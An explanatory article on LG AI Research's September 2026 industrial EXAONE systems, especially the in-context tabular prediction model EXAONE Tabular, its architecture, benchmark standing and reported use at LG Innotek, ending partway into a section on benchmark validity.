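# LG AI Research's industry-specific AI systems of September 2026

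## The September 2026 launch and the background to it

LG AI Research is the central artificial intelligence institute of LG Group, a South Korean conglomerate whose companies make home appliances, displays, batteries, chemicals, camera modules and cosmetics. On 14 September 2026, at its AI Talk Concert in Seoul, the institute presented a set of AI systems for particular industries, four of which have product names. EXAONE Tabular predicts outcomes from tables of factory data, and EXAONE Omni-Inspect looks for defects in pictures of products. EXAONE Discovery searches for new materials and medicines. EXAONE BI, short for Business Intelligence, forecasts share prices and explains its forecasts. The institute also set out plans for a laboratory where robots would carry out experiments chosen by AI, and for factories that AI would largely run. LG calls all of this Expert AI, meaning AI for the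 problems of one industry rather than general-purpose AI.

### The event

The Talk Concert took place at LG Sciencepark, the group's research campus in the Magok area of western Seoul. It was a separate event in earlier years. For 2026, LG made it part of LG SPARK, an eleven-day technology festival on the same campus, according to Financial News' *LG to Work with NVIDIA and Google on AI* (2026).

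Lim Woo-hyung, one of the institute's two co-heads, gave the keynote. He argued that many general-purpose models already produce excellent answers, but that industry needs AI that can handle many variables and the one case in a hundred that breaks the pattern. Honglak Lee, the other co-head, joined a panel with George Cameron, co-founder of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Nam (2026) reported in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* that Lee had seen no evidence of anyone slowing down, but thought companies had become more careful about what they release.

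The evidence for the systems came from LG and its partners. 김's (2026) ZDNet Korea article, *LG, 제조·금융·과학에 '엑사원' 투입…전문가 AI 사업화 속도*, quotes praise from managers at LG Innotek (camera modules and semiconductor substrates), LG Chem, the refiner GS Caltex and Koscom, which supplies IT to the Korean securities market. All four companies belong to LG or work with it on these projects, so they have a stake in the systems' success.

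### The institute and its count of solved problems

LG Group founded the institute on 7 December 2020. LG (2020) announced that 16 affiliates would take part and that the institute would spend about 200 billion won over three years on recruitment and research. It also said it wanted AI to help predict battery life and capacity and find candidate drugs. At the opening ceremony, Kyunghoon Bae, the first head, described the job as solving the affiliates' problems and looking for new business. Lee joined as chief AI scientist from the University of Michigan and Google Brain, Google's AI research group. He and Lim took over as co-heads on 21 July 2025. Lim runs the institute's operations in Korea and its applied research, while Lee leads its research organisation in the United States (The Asia Business Daily, *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads*).

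By the time of the launch, the institute said it had solved more than 100 industrial problems. *LG, 제조·금융·과학 난제 푸는 '전문가 AI' 공개…자율형 공장 앞당긴다* (김, 2026) lists examples involving batteries, drug candidates, detecting defective products, and planning production and materials. After its first year, the institute had counted 18, ranging from chatbots and demand forecasts to personalised medicine and visual inspection (LG, 2021).

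The count is LG's own, and a problem it counts as "solved" may not have changed how people work. One of the institute's projects was an AI scheduler for a petrochemical plant at Daesan. In September 2023 the plant began reviewing the AI's schedules at its weekly planning meeting. Five months later the scheduler's utilisation rate was still only around 10%, according to the developers' account in LG AI Research's *The winners of the LG Awards 2025*. The developers treated this as a crisis and continued working on the project.

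LG's figures for savings and patents need similar care. Hwayoung Lee, who heads AI business development, told reporters at the launch that each project was saving tens of billions of won (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원 "삼성도 원하면 '엑사원 태뷸러' 제공⋯누구와도 협력*). Across a hundred projects that would come to trillions of won, so he presumably meant the largest ones, since he had been speaking of chemical plants, quality inspection and the forecasting of demand and raw-material prices. The institute also reported 368 papers at leading AI conferences and 1,080 patent applications. LG AI Research's *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* had given figures of 363 and 838 in July 2026. An extra 242 applications in about two months is a lot, so the two patent counts probably cover different things.

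### The EXAONE name

EXAONE stands for "Expert AI for Everyone". LG unveiled the first EXAONE model in December 2021, and it handled both text and images, in Korean and English. EXAONE 2.0 followed in July 2023, along with three platforms for customers, including an earlier form of EXAONE Discovery. EXAONE 3.0 and 3.5 came out in 2024. In 2025 LG AI Research released EXAONE Deep, which reasons step by step before it answers, and EXAONE 4.0, which combines that reasoning with ordinary language use. The institute's *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!* gives the sequence through EXAONE 4.0. In 2026 the institute released K-EXAONE, a much larger model for a government programme, in January; EXAONE 4.5, which reasons over images and text together, in April; and K-EXAONE 2.0 at the end of July.

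EXAONE is the name of a family of models, and not all of them are language models. Nam's launch report describes the new industrial systems as resting on "its EXAONE large language model", which is wrong for EXAONE Tabular. The institute trained Tabular from scratch on artificial tables of data, as Eo (2026) explains in *Rediscovering the Value of Field Data* on LG's site, and the version that sorts items into classes has about 20.8 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. K-EXAONE has 236 billion, more than ten thousand times as many. EXAONE Forecast, the model underneath EXAONE BI, learned from two trillion simulated time series, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG's 'EXAONE' Tops Global Industry-Specialized AI for Tabular and Time Series Data*. Evidence about one EXAONE model is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a high score for K-EXAONE on a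 reasoning test has no bearing on whether Tabular can spot a bad battery cell.

### Basic concepts, with a factory example

A production line for phone cameras, for example, records the glue temperature, press pressure, lens batch and dozens of other values for each camera, and a tester at the end marks the camera good or defective. The engineers would like to predict before testing which cameras will fail.

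The usual method is to train a model on past records, adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit the results already on file. This works as long as new cameras resemble the old ones. If the factory changes the lens or the glue, the readings no longer relate to defects in the same way, and the predictions get worse. This change in the data is called distribution shift, or concept drift. Engineers usually respond by retraining the model. They wait until they have collected enough records from the changed line, then adjust the parameters again. Factories add products and processes all the time, which is why, in 김's account, conventional machine learning is slow to deploy there.

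A foundation model is meant to break this cycle. Developers train it once on very broad data, then apply it to many tasks. Language models are the best-known kind, but the data can also be tables, images or time series.

Some foundation models can then adapt through in-context learning. In the camera factory, an engineer gives the model recent records from the changed line, including the test results, along with records of untested cameras. The model predicts the missing results from the examples without changing its parameters. "Zero-shot" is a related term for applying a model to a dataset or task it was not trained on.

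A system described by either term still needs data from the factory. Tabular takes a set of examples with known results along with every set of questions, so the factory has to make cameras on the changed line, test them and record the results before it can get a useful prediction. It avoids the training run and, if the model is good, much of the waiting.

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out with tools, while an ordinary model only returns an answer. On the camera line, an agent might notice that the model's predictions had become less accurate, gather new records, retrain the model and put the new version into service. It might also lower the glue temperature, which would affect every camera made afterward. The word "autonomous" in LG's announcements can refer to either updating the software or changing the manufacturing process.

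### From predicting to acting

LG's main claim at the launch was that its AI has moved beyond answering questions. Jo (2026), in *LG takes industrial AI from answers to action*, writes that LG is building AI that "predicts problems, makes decisions and takes action". Lim was more cautious, telling the audience that the institute had worked for six years to make AI understand the problems of industry and was now preparing the next stage, in which AI judges and acts for itself. When he spoke of AI that takes preventive measures in a factory, he was describing LG's vision of future manufacturing, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*.

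Lee had already said at the 2025 Talk Concert that AI was turning into agents that make their own judgments and act on them. LG (2022) had instead emphasized Expert AI, which it defined as AI that would perform like the top one percent of experts in a field and collaborate with people.

"Predicts, decides and acts" runs together several things that a factory manager would want to keep apart. Four levels make it easier to place a given system:

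1. It predicts. The system warns that a batch of cameras will probably fail, and people work out why and what to do.
2. It recommends. The system proposes a lower glue temperature, and an engineer decides whether to try it and makes the change.
3. It acts after a person approves. The system prepares the new setting, an engineer confirms it, and the system then applies it to the machine.
4. It acts alone. The system changes the setting by itself, and people find out from the log or from the cameras.

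LG has years of experience with AI that makes recommendations. The Daesan scheduler proposed plans that people reviewed in a meeting. In 2022 LG Innotek was using AI to recommend process conditions for centring a camera's lens on its sensor, which LG credited with cutting the time for that adjustment by more than half. Letting AI act alone is a much bigger step than it may appear, because a wrong prediction can then lead to a wrong machine setting without anyone checking it. One product can also have different levels of autonomy for different jobs. An inspection system might choose its own training images but still leave it to a worker to discard a part.

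### What was running on the day

The table gives the position on 14 September 2026, mainly from the reports by 김 and 장.

| System | Field | Task | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | Manufacturing | Predicts quality and defects from tables of process data | In use at LG Innotek |
| EXAONE Omni-Inspect | Manufacturing | Finds defects in images of products | Planned for real inspection lines before the end of 2026 |
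| Visual inspection agent | Manufacturing | Selects and labels images and trains the inspection model | In development |
| EXAONE Discovery | Science | Designs materials and predicts the results of synthesis | In use in research projects; trial with GS Caltex |
| EXAONE BI, with EXAONE Forecast | Finance | Scores the four-week outlook for listed companies' shares and explains the score | In use for US and Korean companies |
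| Autonomous laboratory | Science | AI picks experiments, robots run them, AI learns from the results | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Autonomous factory | Manufacturing | An "AI orchestrator" coordinates robots, inspection and production | Long-term plan; robot model in development |

The reports disagree about the visual inspection agent. 장 writes as if it already labels data and updates the inspection model by itself. 김 says it is still in development, and 황 (2026), in *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준*, also describes it as something LG intends to build. 김's and 황's accounts are more believable, because Omni-Inspect itself had not yet reached a working inspection line.

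Most of what LG presented had been public, or in use, before that day. LG first showed EXAONE Discovery in December 2022, as a platform that reads scientific papers and patents. By the following summer, it expected the platform to cut research and development from 40 months to five (LG, 2023). In July 2026, at the machine learning conference ICML, the institute demonstrated Discovery again with two of its products: Rhamsydil, a candidate ingredient against hair loss, and a cooling fluid for data centres. It also showed EXAONE BI there, and by then the American share service was already on sale through the London Stock Exchange Group.

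LG had already announced Tabular and Forecast on 7 August. At that point it planned a proof of concept (a limited trial to see whether a method works) for Tabular in battery manufacturing during the second half of the year. On 9 September Eo described Tabular as already deployed for detecting defects in battery cells. The trial may have gone quickly, or "deployed" may include the trial. LG Innotek is the safer example of regular use, because one of its own managers described what had changed there.

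Omni-Inspect also has a long history. In 2021 the institute was already working on visual inspection that would stay accurate when a factory introduced new models, and was preparing to commercialise it. The launch mostly added detail: LG Innotek's results with Tabular, a deadline for Omni-Inspect, a starting date for the laboratory, and an offer to sell companies outside the group the kind of AI that LG's own factories had been using.

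## EXAONE Tabular: predicting from tables without retraining

EXAONE Tabular predicts one column of a table from the others. In the camera factory, each row is a camera, each column holds one kind of reading, and the column to predict is the test result. The task is classification if that column holds categories, such as good and defective, and regression if it holds a number, such as picture sharpness. Of the systems LG presented in September 2026, this one is the easiest for outsiders to judge, because LG AI Research has published the trained model and other research groups have compared their own models with it.

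### Boosted trees, the usual method

Engineers have mostly used boosted decision trees for this work. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions: is the glue above 60 °C, and if so, is the pressure below 4 bar? Each path through the questions ends in a prediction. One tree is crude, so a boosting program builds hundreds in sequence. It builds the first tree, measures that tree's errors on the past records, and builds the second tree to predict those errors. Each step adds a small correction:

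F_new(x) = F_old(x) + η · h(x)

Here x is a row of readings, h is the newest tree and η is a small step size. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs of this kind.

The method suits factory records. Each question in a tree only compares a reading with a threshold, so columns can use different units, such as degrees and bar. Trees also cope with missing entries and with a mixture of numbers and categories, according to *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), the report on Google's rival to EXAONE Tabular. But every dataset needs its own trees and a search for good settings, such as the number of trees and the size of the step. Including that search, LightGBM needs a median of 417 seconds of training per 1,000 rows and CatBoost 1,346, according to *EXAONE Tabular*, LG AI Research's model card (the documentation published with the weights).

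### What goes in and what comes out

The alternative goes back to TabPFN, a model by Noah Hollmann and colleagues. They trained one network on a great many artificial tables, and it could then predict on small real tables without further training. Kong and colleagues write the idea as a formula:

f_θ(D, x) ≈ p(y | x, D)

D is the set of rows with known results, x is a new row, y is its missing result and θ stands for the network's parameters. This is in-context learning because θ stays fixed and D is part of the input.

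In LG's terms, the rows with known results are the support set and the rows to predict are the query set. Like standard machine-learning tools, the software has a "fit" command, but here it stores the support rows and prepares to scale the columns, without training the network. The network then takes both sets together and computes all the missing results in a forward pass, meaning the data runs once through the network from the first layer to the last.

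For classification, the model outputs a probability for each class, such as a 7% chance that a camera is defective. For regression, it outputs 999 numbers per row, called quantiles, which together describe the range of possible outcomes and how likely each part of it is. The 500th is the median, and the 950th is the value that the true result should fall below 95% of the time. A factory can use that range because a part with a good expected measurement may still have a one-in-ten chance of being out of tolerance.

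Such an output is usually trained with the pinball loss, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses for a competing model with the same 999 levels. Suppose the network predicts q for level α and the true value is y. The penalty is α(y − q) if y is higher than q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is lower. At the 95% level, the penalty for a guess that is too low is therefore 19 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so training pushes q upward until about 95% of outcomes lie below it.

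LG's software normally uses the 999 quantiles to compute an average over the central 99.8% of the distribution, and returns only that average. An engineer who wants the chance of exceeding a tolerance has to work with the code underneath the standard command.

"One forward pass" is also a simplification, because the software prepares eight versions of the table, runs the network on each and combines the answers. For regression it does this twice by default, once with the original columns and once with 16 extra columns that summarise the others. If the support set has about 10,000 rows or more, the regression software also holds back a fifth of them, tests which versions predict those rows best and gives those versions more weight. So the software does a little fitting to each dataset, but the network's parameters never change.

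### The Cross-Axis Summary Transformer

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Transformers use attention, which updates one item using information from others. EXAONE Tabular starts by representing each table cell as a list of 192 numbers. To update cell i, the network gives every other cell j a weight that reflects its relevance to cell i. The weight is proportional to exp(a_i · b_j / √d), where a_i and b_j are lists of length d that the network computes from the two cells. The network then adds the weighted contents of the other cells to cell i.

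Letting every cell attend to every other would take a great deal of computation. A table of 1,000 rows and 50 columns has 50,000 cells, which makes 2.5 billion pairs. Attending across the columns within each row takes only 2.5 million pairs, and attending across the rows within each column takes 50 million. Doing the two in turn covers the whole table with about a fiftieth of the computation.

LG's architecture, the Cross-Axis Summary Transformer (CAST), alternates between these two directions in each of its 12 layers. If a camera had unusually hot glue, its glue-temperature cell takes in information across the columns from the same camera's press pressure, and across the rows from the glue-temperature cells of cameras with known results. By the second layer, the glue-temperature cells also carry information about pressure, so the network can compare this camera with others that had both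 hot glue and low pressure. Cells draw only on the support rows when they attend across rows, so the prediction for one untested camera does not depend on which other untested cameras the engineer submits with it.

CAST also has summary tokens, extra lists of numbers that gather information from many cells and pass it back to them. There are three at the feature (column) level and 32 at the row level. According to Eo, column and row summaries exchange information only through the cells. An adjustment called SSMax keeps attention focused as the number of rows grows. Without it, the attention weights would spread over thousands of rows, and the few relevant rows would have little influence.

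Many competing models instead compress each row early. Google's TabFM first mixes information across columns and rows, much as CAST does, but then compresses each row into a list of 1,024 numbers. A separate 24-layer network, which holds nearly all of TabFM's parameters, compares those lists to make the prediction. TabPFN-3, the 2026 successor to Hollmann's model, and an open model called TabICLv2 also compress rows. Kong and Das (2026) explain in *Introducing TabFM* that comparing compressed rows takes far less computation than comparing the full grid, especially in large tables.

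Compressing a row could discard a detail that the network needs later, when it compares that row with others. CAST instead keeps every cell to the last layer. For a table of 100 columns, that means 19,200 numbers per row rather than 1,024, which requires more computation and memory.

Eo describes the network as gradually refining its representation of the table with depth. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Depth*, tested a similar idea on 38 classification datasets. They fitted a simple classifier to the network's final layer, applied it to the earlier layers, and measured how much the predictions changed from layer to layer. In EXAONE Tabular, 61% of the change came in the last third of the network, compared with a little over a third if it had been spread evenly. The share was 84% for TabICLv2 and 52% for TabPFN-3. The refinement is therefore real but concentrated in the later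 layers, and keeping the cells intact does not by itself spread it evenly.

Some press coverage gives LG's model 26 million parameters, but the model card lists 20,807,866 for classification and 21,110,247 for regression, which are the better figures for the published model. The size of Google's TabFM is less clear. Eo puts it at 1.64 billion parameters, "over 78 times larger" than LG's model, while Kong and colleagues describe a TabFM of 408.7 million. A conversion of Google's published weights, amaye15's *tabfm-rs*, is listed at 2 billion, which fits Eo's figure after rounding. Doubling the network's width while keeping the same 24 layers would roughly quadruple its parameters, so Google probably published a wide version in June and described a narrower one in September. LG's model is about a twentieth the size of the narrower version.

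### Training on invented tables

The artificial tables behind EXAONE Tabular come from LG AI Research's own program, which uses what statisticians call structural causal models. The program first draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back. It then gives each variable a random rule for computing its value from its causes:

x_j = f_j(causes of x_j, noise)

One graph might resemble a factory, where humidity affects glue thickness, and glue thickness and pressure together affect the position of a lens. Most graphs will not resemble anything in particular. The rules relating the variables include smooth curves and tree-like thresholds. After computing the rows, the program turns some numbers into categories, distorts others, and removes values in patterns meant to imitate gaps in real records.

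For each invented table, the network gets some rows with their results and has to predict the results of the rest. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Since each table comes from a different graph, memorising one would not help with the next, so the network improves by learning a general method for working out, from a few hundred labelled rows, which columns matter and how.

Press reports say LG trained the model on more than 100 million tables, and Eo says it used not "a single row" of real data. Both can be true if the tables were synthetic. The number is plausible, since Kong and Das report hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets for TabFM, and the training recipe that Cai and colleagues followed has 550,000 steps with 64 tables in each, or about 35 million tables. Nobody could realistically collect 100 million varied industrial tables from real companies, because most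 keep such data secret.

The quality of the invented tables may matter as much as the architecture. Cheng and colleagues kept TabICLv2's architecture and improved only the program that generates its training tables. This raised its regression score on the TabArena benchmark by 228 points, two-thirds of the total improvement they achieved, but its classification score by only 12. LG's generator is proprietary, and the published package contains only what is needed to make predictions, so outsiders cannot run the same experiment on EXAONE Tabular or tell how much of its performance comes from CAST and how much from the tables.

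LG's two accounts of missing values conflict. According to Eo, the network takes gaps directly as input and represents whether each value is present or absent. According to the card, the software first replaces each missing value with a mean. An engineer can submit a table with gaps in either case, but after the replacement, the network cannot tell a gap from an average reading unless the software also marks the gap, and the card describes no such marker. The card documents the downloadable software, so it is the safer guide to how that version behaves. The difference could matter in a factory. If a temperature sensor cuts out whenever the glue overheats, a missing reading is a sign of overheating, and replacing it with the average temperature removes that sign from the data.

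### TabArena and what an Elo score means

LG's main evidence comes from TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real prediction tasks, 38 classification and 13 regression. The tables have 700 to 150,000 rows. TabArena divides each dataset several times into rows with known results and rows to predict, for 816 splits in all. It then compares every pair of methods on every split.

It turns the wins and losses into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The default version of random forest, an older tree method, has a fixed score of 1,000. A gap between two scores corresponds to an expected rate of wins:

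P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A 10-point gap means the higher-scoring method wins about 51% of the time, and a 113-point gap means it wins about 66% of the time. The table shows the scores from LG AI Research's card and win rates calculated from the overall scores.

| Model | Overall | Classification | Regression | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows | Expected wins for EXAONE Tabular |
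|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,755 | 1,759 | 1,883 | 0.605 | – |
| TabFM | 1,765 | 1,746 | 1,993 | 6.985 | 49% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,642 | 1,635 | 1,793 | 0.399 | 66% |
| TabICLv2 | 1,569 | 1,574 | 1,672 | 0.151 | 74% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,410 | 1,415 | 1,477 | 2.639 | 88% |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,357 | 1,364 | 1,404 | 1.689 | 91% |

EXAONE Tabular's clearest result is against boosted trees. Without tuning, it should beat a carefully tuned LightGBM on almost nine out of ten splits, and its preparation takes 5.79 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 417 for LightGBM. These results support LG's central claim that a factory can skip training and still get good predictions, at least when the labelled rows resemble the rows to predict.

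The comparison with Google is much closer than LG's announcement suggested. In August The Investor, a Korean business news site, reported that EXAONE Tabular had scored 1,760 against 1,749 for TabFM. Those are almost exactly the classification scores on the card. TabFM leads by 10 points overall and by 110 in regression, where that margin would give it about 65% of the wins. "First in the world" was therefore true of classification, where EXAONE Tabular leads by 13 points, or about 52% of wins.

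Such small margins are well within the uncertainty. In the later TabArena results that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, the error bars on EXAONE Tabular's overall score extend from 50 points below to 68 above, and TabFM's about 100 points each way. With only 51 datasets, replacing a few could reverse the order.

Elo also ignores how much a method wins by. Kong and colleagues report another measure, which they call improvability. For each dataset it compares a method's error with the lowest error of any method:

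improvability = 1 − (lowest error / the method's error)

In the classification results, TabFM and EXAONE Tabular are practically tied on Elo, at 1,768.6 and 1,768.0. But TabFM's average improvability, which measures how far a model falls behind the best method on each dataset, averaged over the datasets, is 6.1%, and EXAONE Tabular's is 9.5%. LG's model wins about as often as TabFM but falls further behind the best method when it loses. A manufacturer with one particular dataset may care more about that gap than about the ranking.

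In the same report, TabFM beat EXAONE Tabular on 65.7% of individual splits across both kinds of task, more than one would expect from the Elo gaps. The two measures differ because Elo depends on results against all 67 methods in the comparison and gives each dataset equal weight, while the 65.7% counts each direct comparison between the two models once. Kong and colleagues work for Google and had an incentive to report the figure, but it does suggest that the two models are less evenly matched than their Elo scores imply.

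EXAONE Tabular predicts about 11 times faster than TabFM, partly because it runs fewer versions of each table (eight against TabFM's 32, by Eo's count) and partly because its network is smaller. TabICLv2 is larger, with about 28 million parameters, but predicts four times faster than EXAONE Tabular, probably because it compresses its rows. TabPFN-3 is also faster than EXAONE Tabular. Any of these models would be fast enough for a plant that tests a few thousand parts an hour. Speed matters more to a company running many lines on a limited number of graphics processors.

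### Three more benchmarks

LG also reports results on three other public collections. BCCO has 106 classification and 50 regression datasets, many of them with missing values. LG's version of TALENT has 188 classification and 100 regression datasets. On both, EXAONE Tabular came second to TabFM in classification and first in regression, the reverse of its TabArena results. The gaps were small. In classification, EXAONE Tabular scored 0.792 against TabFM's 0.799 on BCCO, and 0.857 against 0.863 on TALENT. In regression, it scored 0.799 against 0.792 on BCCO, and 0.736 against 0.733 on TALENT.

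Cai and colleagues ranked 17 methods on a slightly larger version of TALENT, using Elo instead of average scores. TabFM came first in both classification and regression. EXAONE Tabular came third in regression, fourth in classification and third overall. LG's first place in TALENT regression was therefore by a margin of only 0.003 and did not hold under a different scoring method. Cai and colleagues' ranking is also uncertain, because the Elo scores on TALENT shift by 200 points or more depending on the order in which the program processes the datasets, and EXAONE Tabular was second overall by average rank.

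ScoringBench uses 102 regression datasets to test both the full range of predicted outcomes and the single best guess. One measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels. A model does well by giving narrow ranges when it can be accurate and wide ones when it cannot. EXAONE Tabular had the best average rank among 51 entries, 6.07, just ahead of TabPFN-3 at 6.16. It led by more on R², which scores only the best guess, with an average rank of 8.75 to 10.03.

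LG's model won this comparison, which is useful support for the 999 quantiles. The card shows every ScoringBench model family that also appears in its TabArena table, but these do not include TabFM, which beats LG's model in TabArena regression.

### Its standing by the end of October 2026

Other groups' models soon overtook EXAONE Tabular. In results published by Cheng and colleagues, it ranked tenth of 99 methods on TabArena by the end of October, with an overall score of 1,742. It ranked tenth in classification and eleventh in regression. Kumo-Tabular led with 1,957, followed by LimiX-2 with 1,948. With its 215-point lead, Kumo-Tabular would beat LG's model on about 78% of splits.

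The nine entries ahead of it include different sizes of the same model and come from six families: Kumo-Tabular, LimiX-2, TabPFN-3.5, TabFM, Causilo and Mitra-v2. EXAONE Tabular ranked above TabPFN-3 and all the boosted trees. It ranked ninth of 41 on BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets with harder splits between known and unknown rows.

In the same month, Cai and colleagues placed it second of 37 on TabArena, with a score of 1,850. The results differ because the comparisons include different models. Theirs includes TabFM and TabPFN-3 but leaves out Kumo-Tabular, LimiX-2, TabPFN-3.5, Causilo and Mitra-v2. Elo scores depend on which other models are included, so the same model can score 1,755, 1,742 or 1,850, and only scores within one table can be compared.

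Each of these papers presents a rival model, and its authors gain if that model does well. Yet both Cai et al. and Cheng et al. ranked EXAONE Tabular above their own models on TabArena. LG's model appears to have been one of the two best of its kind in August, and still good but no longer near the top by the end of October. Its small size has also become less unusual. Causilo, which has roughly as many parameters as TabICLv2, scored 1,780 overall, level with TabFM.

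EXAONE Tabular's drop on the leaderboard may matter little to LG's factories. Moving from tuned tree models to any of these models brings the large improvement, and a plant that already uses EXAONE Tabular would gain less by switching to a newer one. The leaderboard gives a company choosing a model today no particular reason to pick LG's, and the published weights are licensed only for non-commercial use.

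### Limits on the tables it can take

The classifier can distinguish up to ten classes directly. For more, the software breaks the problem into yes-or-no questions. If a factory has 25 types of defect, the software assigns each type a different pattern of answers, the network predicts each answer separately, and the software picks the type whose pattern fits the predictions best. The computation required increases with the number of classes.

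The classifier also takes at most 100 columns, which is a tight limit for a production line with several hundred sensors. For a wider table, the software runs the network once on a sample of up to 512 rows, measures how much attention each column receives, and keeps the top 100. Users cannot turn this off. The software could easily drop a sensor that matters only for a rare fault, because the sample may contain few or no examples of that fault.

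The regression model takes up to 1,024 columns. If a table has more, the software tests each column separately against the result and keeps those most strongly related to it. This misses columns that matter only in combination. For example, if hot glue causes trouble at low pressure but helps at high pressure, glue temperature may have almost no overall relation to the result, and the software may discard that column.

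All input has to be numeric, so names and codes, such as the supplier of a lens, must first be converted to numbers. LG AI Research suggests giving each value a fixed number and leaving any new value blank. Because the software also fills gaps, this could cause errors that a factory would not notice. For example, if suppliers A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and lenses arrive from a new supplier, D, the software leaves D blank and then fills the blank with the mean. If the mean is close to 2, the network would treat D's lenses much like B's. An engineer can avoid this by giving each supplier its own yes-or-no column, but that uses up more of the 100 columns.

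Very large support sets are also a problem, because above a set limit the software uses only a sample of the labelled rows. A factory with millions of records cannot simply submit them all, so a person or program has to choose which to include. This choice directly affects the predictions, because the support rows do the job that training does for other models. Cheng and colleagues warn that wrong labels or outdated examples can "silently degrade predictions" in any model of this type. If half the support rows come from before a change of glue, the network will still return a confident-looking probability for each new camera.

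## EXAONE Tabular in LG's factories

The only figures LG has given for EXAONE Tabular in a working factory come from LG Innotek. The company makes smartphone camera modules, car parts, and chip substrates, the thin boards that connect a chip to a device's main circuit board. Chiang (2026) writes in *LG Innotek targets 2028 glass substrate supply as it expands beyond smartphones* that the company wants to rely less on smartphone cameras. 고 (2026) reports in *LG이노텍, 반도체 기판 약진···사업 수익구조 다변화* that operating profit from substrates rose 69.2% from a year earlier to 135.7 billion won, and that the company is reorganising its production sites in Vietnam and in Gumi, South Korea.

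A new phone model or a move to another plant changes the data that a production line records.

### What changed at LG Innotek

LG Innotek's earlier models used conventional machine learning, so engineers had to retrain them after each such change (서, 2026, *LG이노텍, 엑사원으로 공정변화 예측 85% 빨라졌다*). Yoo Jung-sun, who is in charge of AI transformation at LG Innotek, said at the launch that retraining took at least 14 days (more than 300 hours) of production and operating data. EXAONE Tabular needed at most 50 hours of data to make predictions that reflected the new conditions, according to 김.

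If the camera factory changed its glue at 8 a.m. on a Monday and ran day and night, engineers using the old method could start retraining two weeks later. With EXAONE Tabular, they could give the model its examples by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. Until then, they would have to rely on the tests at the end of the line.

Yoo also said the predictions were good enough to persuade customers. A phone maker, for example, may want evidence before it accepts a change in how a parts supplier checks quality. Yoo described a system that makes predictions, and nothing in 김's account suggests that it also adjusts machines or stops a line.

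### What the 85 percent measures

LG says the model cut response time by about 85%, but press reports describe this time differently. 김 calls it the lead time for the model to respond, 서 calls it the time to respond to changed process conditions, and Nam calls it "the time needed to respond to model changes". None of them shows a calculation, but Yoo's figures suggest one. Going from 14 days (336 hours) to 50 hours is a cut of 85.1%, while going from 300 hours to 50 is a cut of 83%. The 85% therefore probably measures how much less production data LG Innotek needs before the model can respond to a change, though LG has not explained the figure.

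On this reading, the figure is not a reduction in defects, scrap or costs. It is not a measure of computing speed either, although 서's headline says that prediction became 85% faster. (An 85% cut in waiting time would in any case make the response almost seven times as fast.)

It may also overstate the reduction for the whole process, because engineers still have to check a model's predictions before relying on them. If checking took three days under both methods, the total would fall from 17 days to about five, a cut of 70%.

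LG has not published the prediction error before and after the switch, the number of lines involved or the length of the trial. Without the error figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new predictions are better than the old ones, equally good, or slightly worse but available sooner. The result could also come from a single favourable process, since the number of lines is unknown.

Another missing result is how well the old method does with the same 50 hours of data, which would be easy to test. At the rate on LG AI Research's model card, tuning and training LightGBM, a commonly used tree program, on 50,000 rows would take about six hours, so retraining does not explain the two weeks. LG Innotek presumably waited 14 days because its old models were not accurate enough with less data. If so, EXAONE Tabular's achievement is that it learns more from a small table. But if the 14 days were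 partly habit or caution, LG Innotek could have achieved some of the 85% reduction without a new model.

A short wait is hardest to manage when defects are rare, because few of them occur in that time. A line that makes 1,000 cameras an hour with one defect per thousand would produce 50 defective cameras in 50 hours and 336 in two weeks. If a particular fault causes a tenth of the defects, the model would have about five examples of it after 50 hours.

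### Battery cells, missing data and further trials

According to Eo, LG also uses the model to predict the quality of finished battery cells and flag possible defects early. Early warning helps because some faults show up only after manufacturers have charged the finished cells and stored them for days. Eo does not name the plant or give figures for accuracy or savings, and the work may still be at the trial stage.

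LG planned further trials in healthcare and finance for the second half of 2026 and intended to turn successful ones into products, according to 황 (2026), *LG '엑사원', 산업 데이터 예측 세계 1위⋯구글·알리바바 제쳐*. At the launch, Hwayoung Lee of LG AI Research described possible uses such as predicting changes in intensive-care patients from their vital signs and forecasting quality and energy use in drug production (황). LG has not reported results from either use.

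Factory records often have gaps, and LG tested the model with 20% of all input values missing and reported that its predictions remained stable. This test would be hard for a method that discards incomplete rows. If the gaps fall at random in a table with 50 columns, an average row lacks ten values and only about one row in 70,000 is complete, so such a method would have almost no data left.

Random gaps are easier to handle because other columns often carry similar information, whereas a broken sensor removes the same column from every row for hours. 김 does not report which kind of gap LG tested or how much accuracy the model could lose and still be called "stable".

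LG Innotek plans to extend EXAONE Tabular to all its manufacturing, including camera modules and substrates, as a step toward the largely automated factory LG envisions. By the end of 2026, LG AI Research plans to enable the model to predict several columns at once and to reason in steps before answering. The first ability would suit a camera tester that records sharpness, tilt and focus together, since the current model needs a separate run for each. A larger model that also accepts text is planned for 2027.

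### Whether benchmarks predict factory performance

TabArena, where EXAONE Tabular scores highly, splits each table's rows at random. Such a split suits data that is independent and identically distributed (IID). On a camera line, a random split would let the model predict a camera from others made seconds before and after it, with the same glue and lens batch. But the factory needs predictions for tomorrow's cameras, which may come from a new batch.

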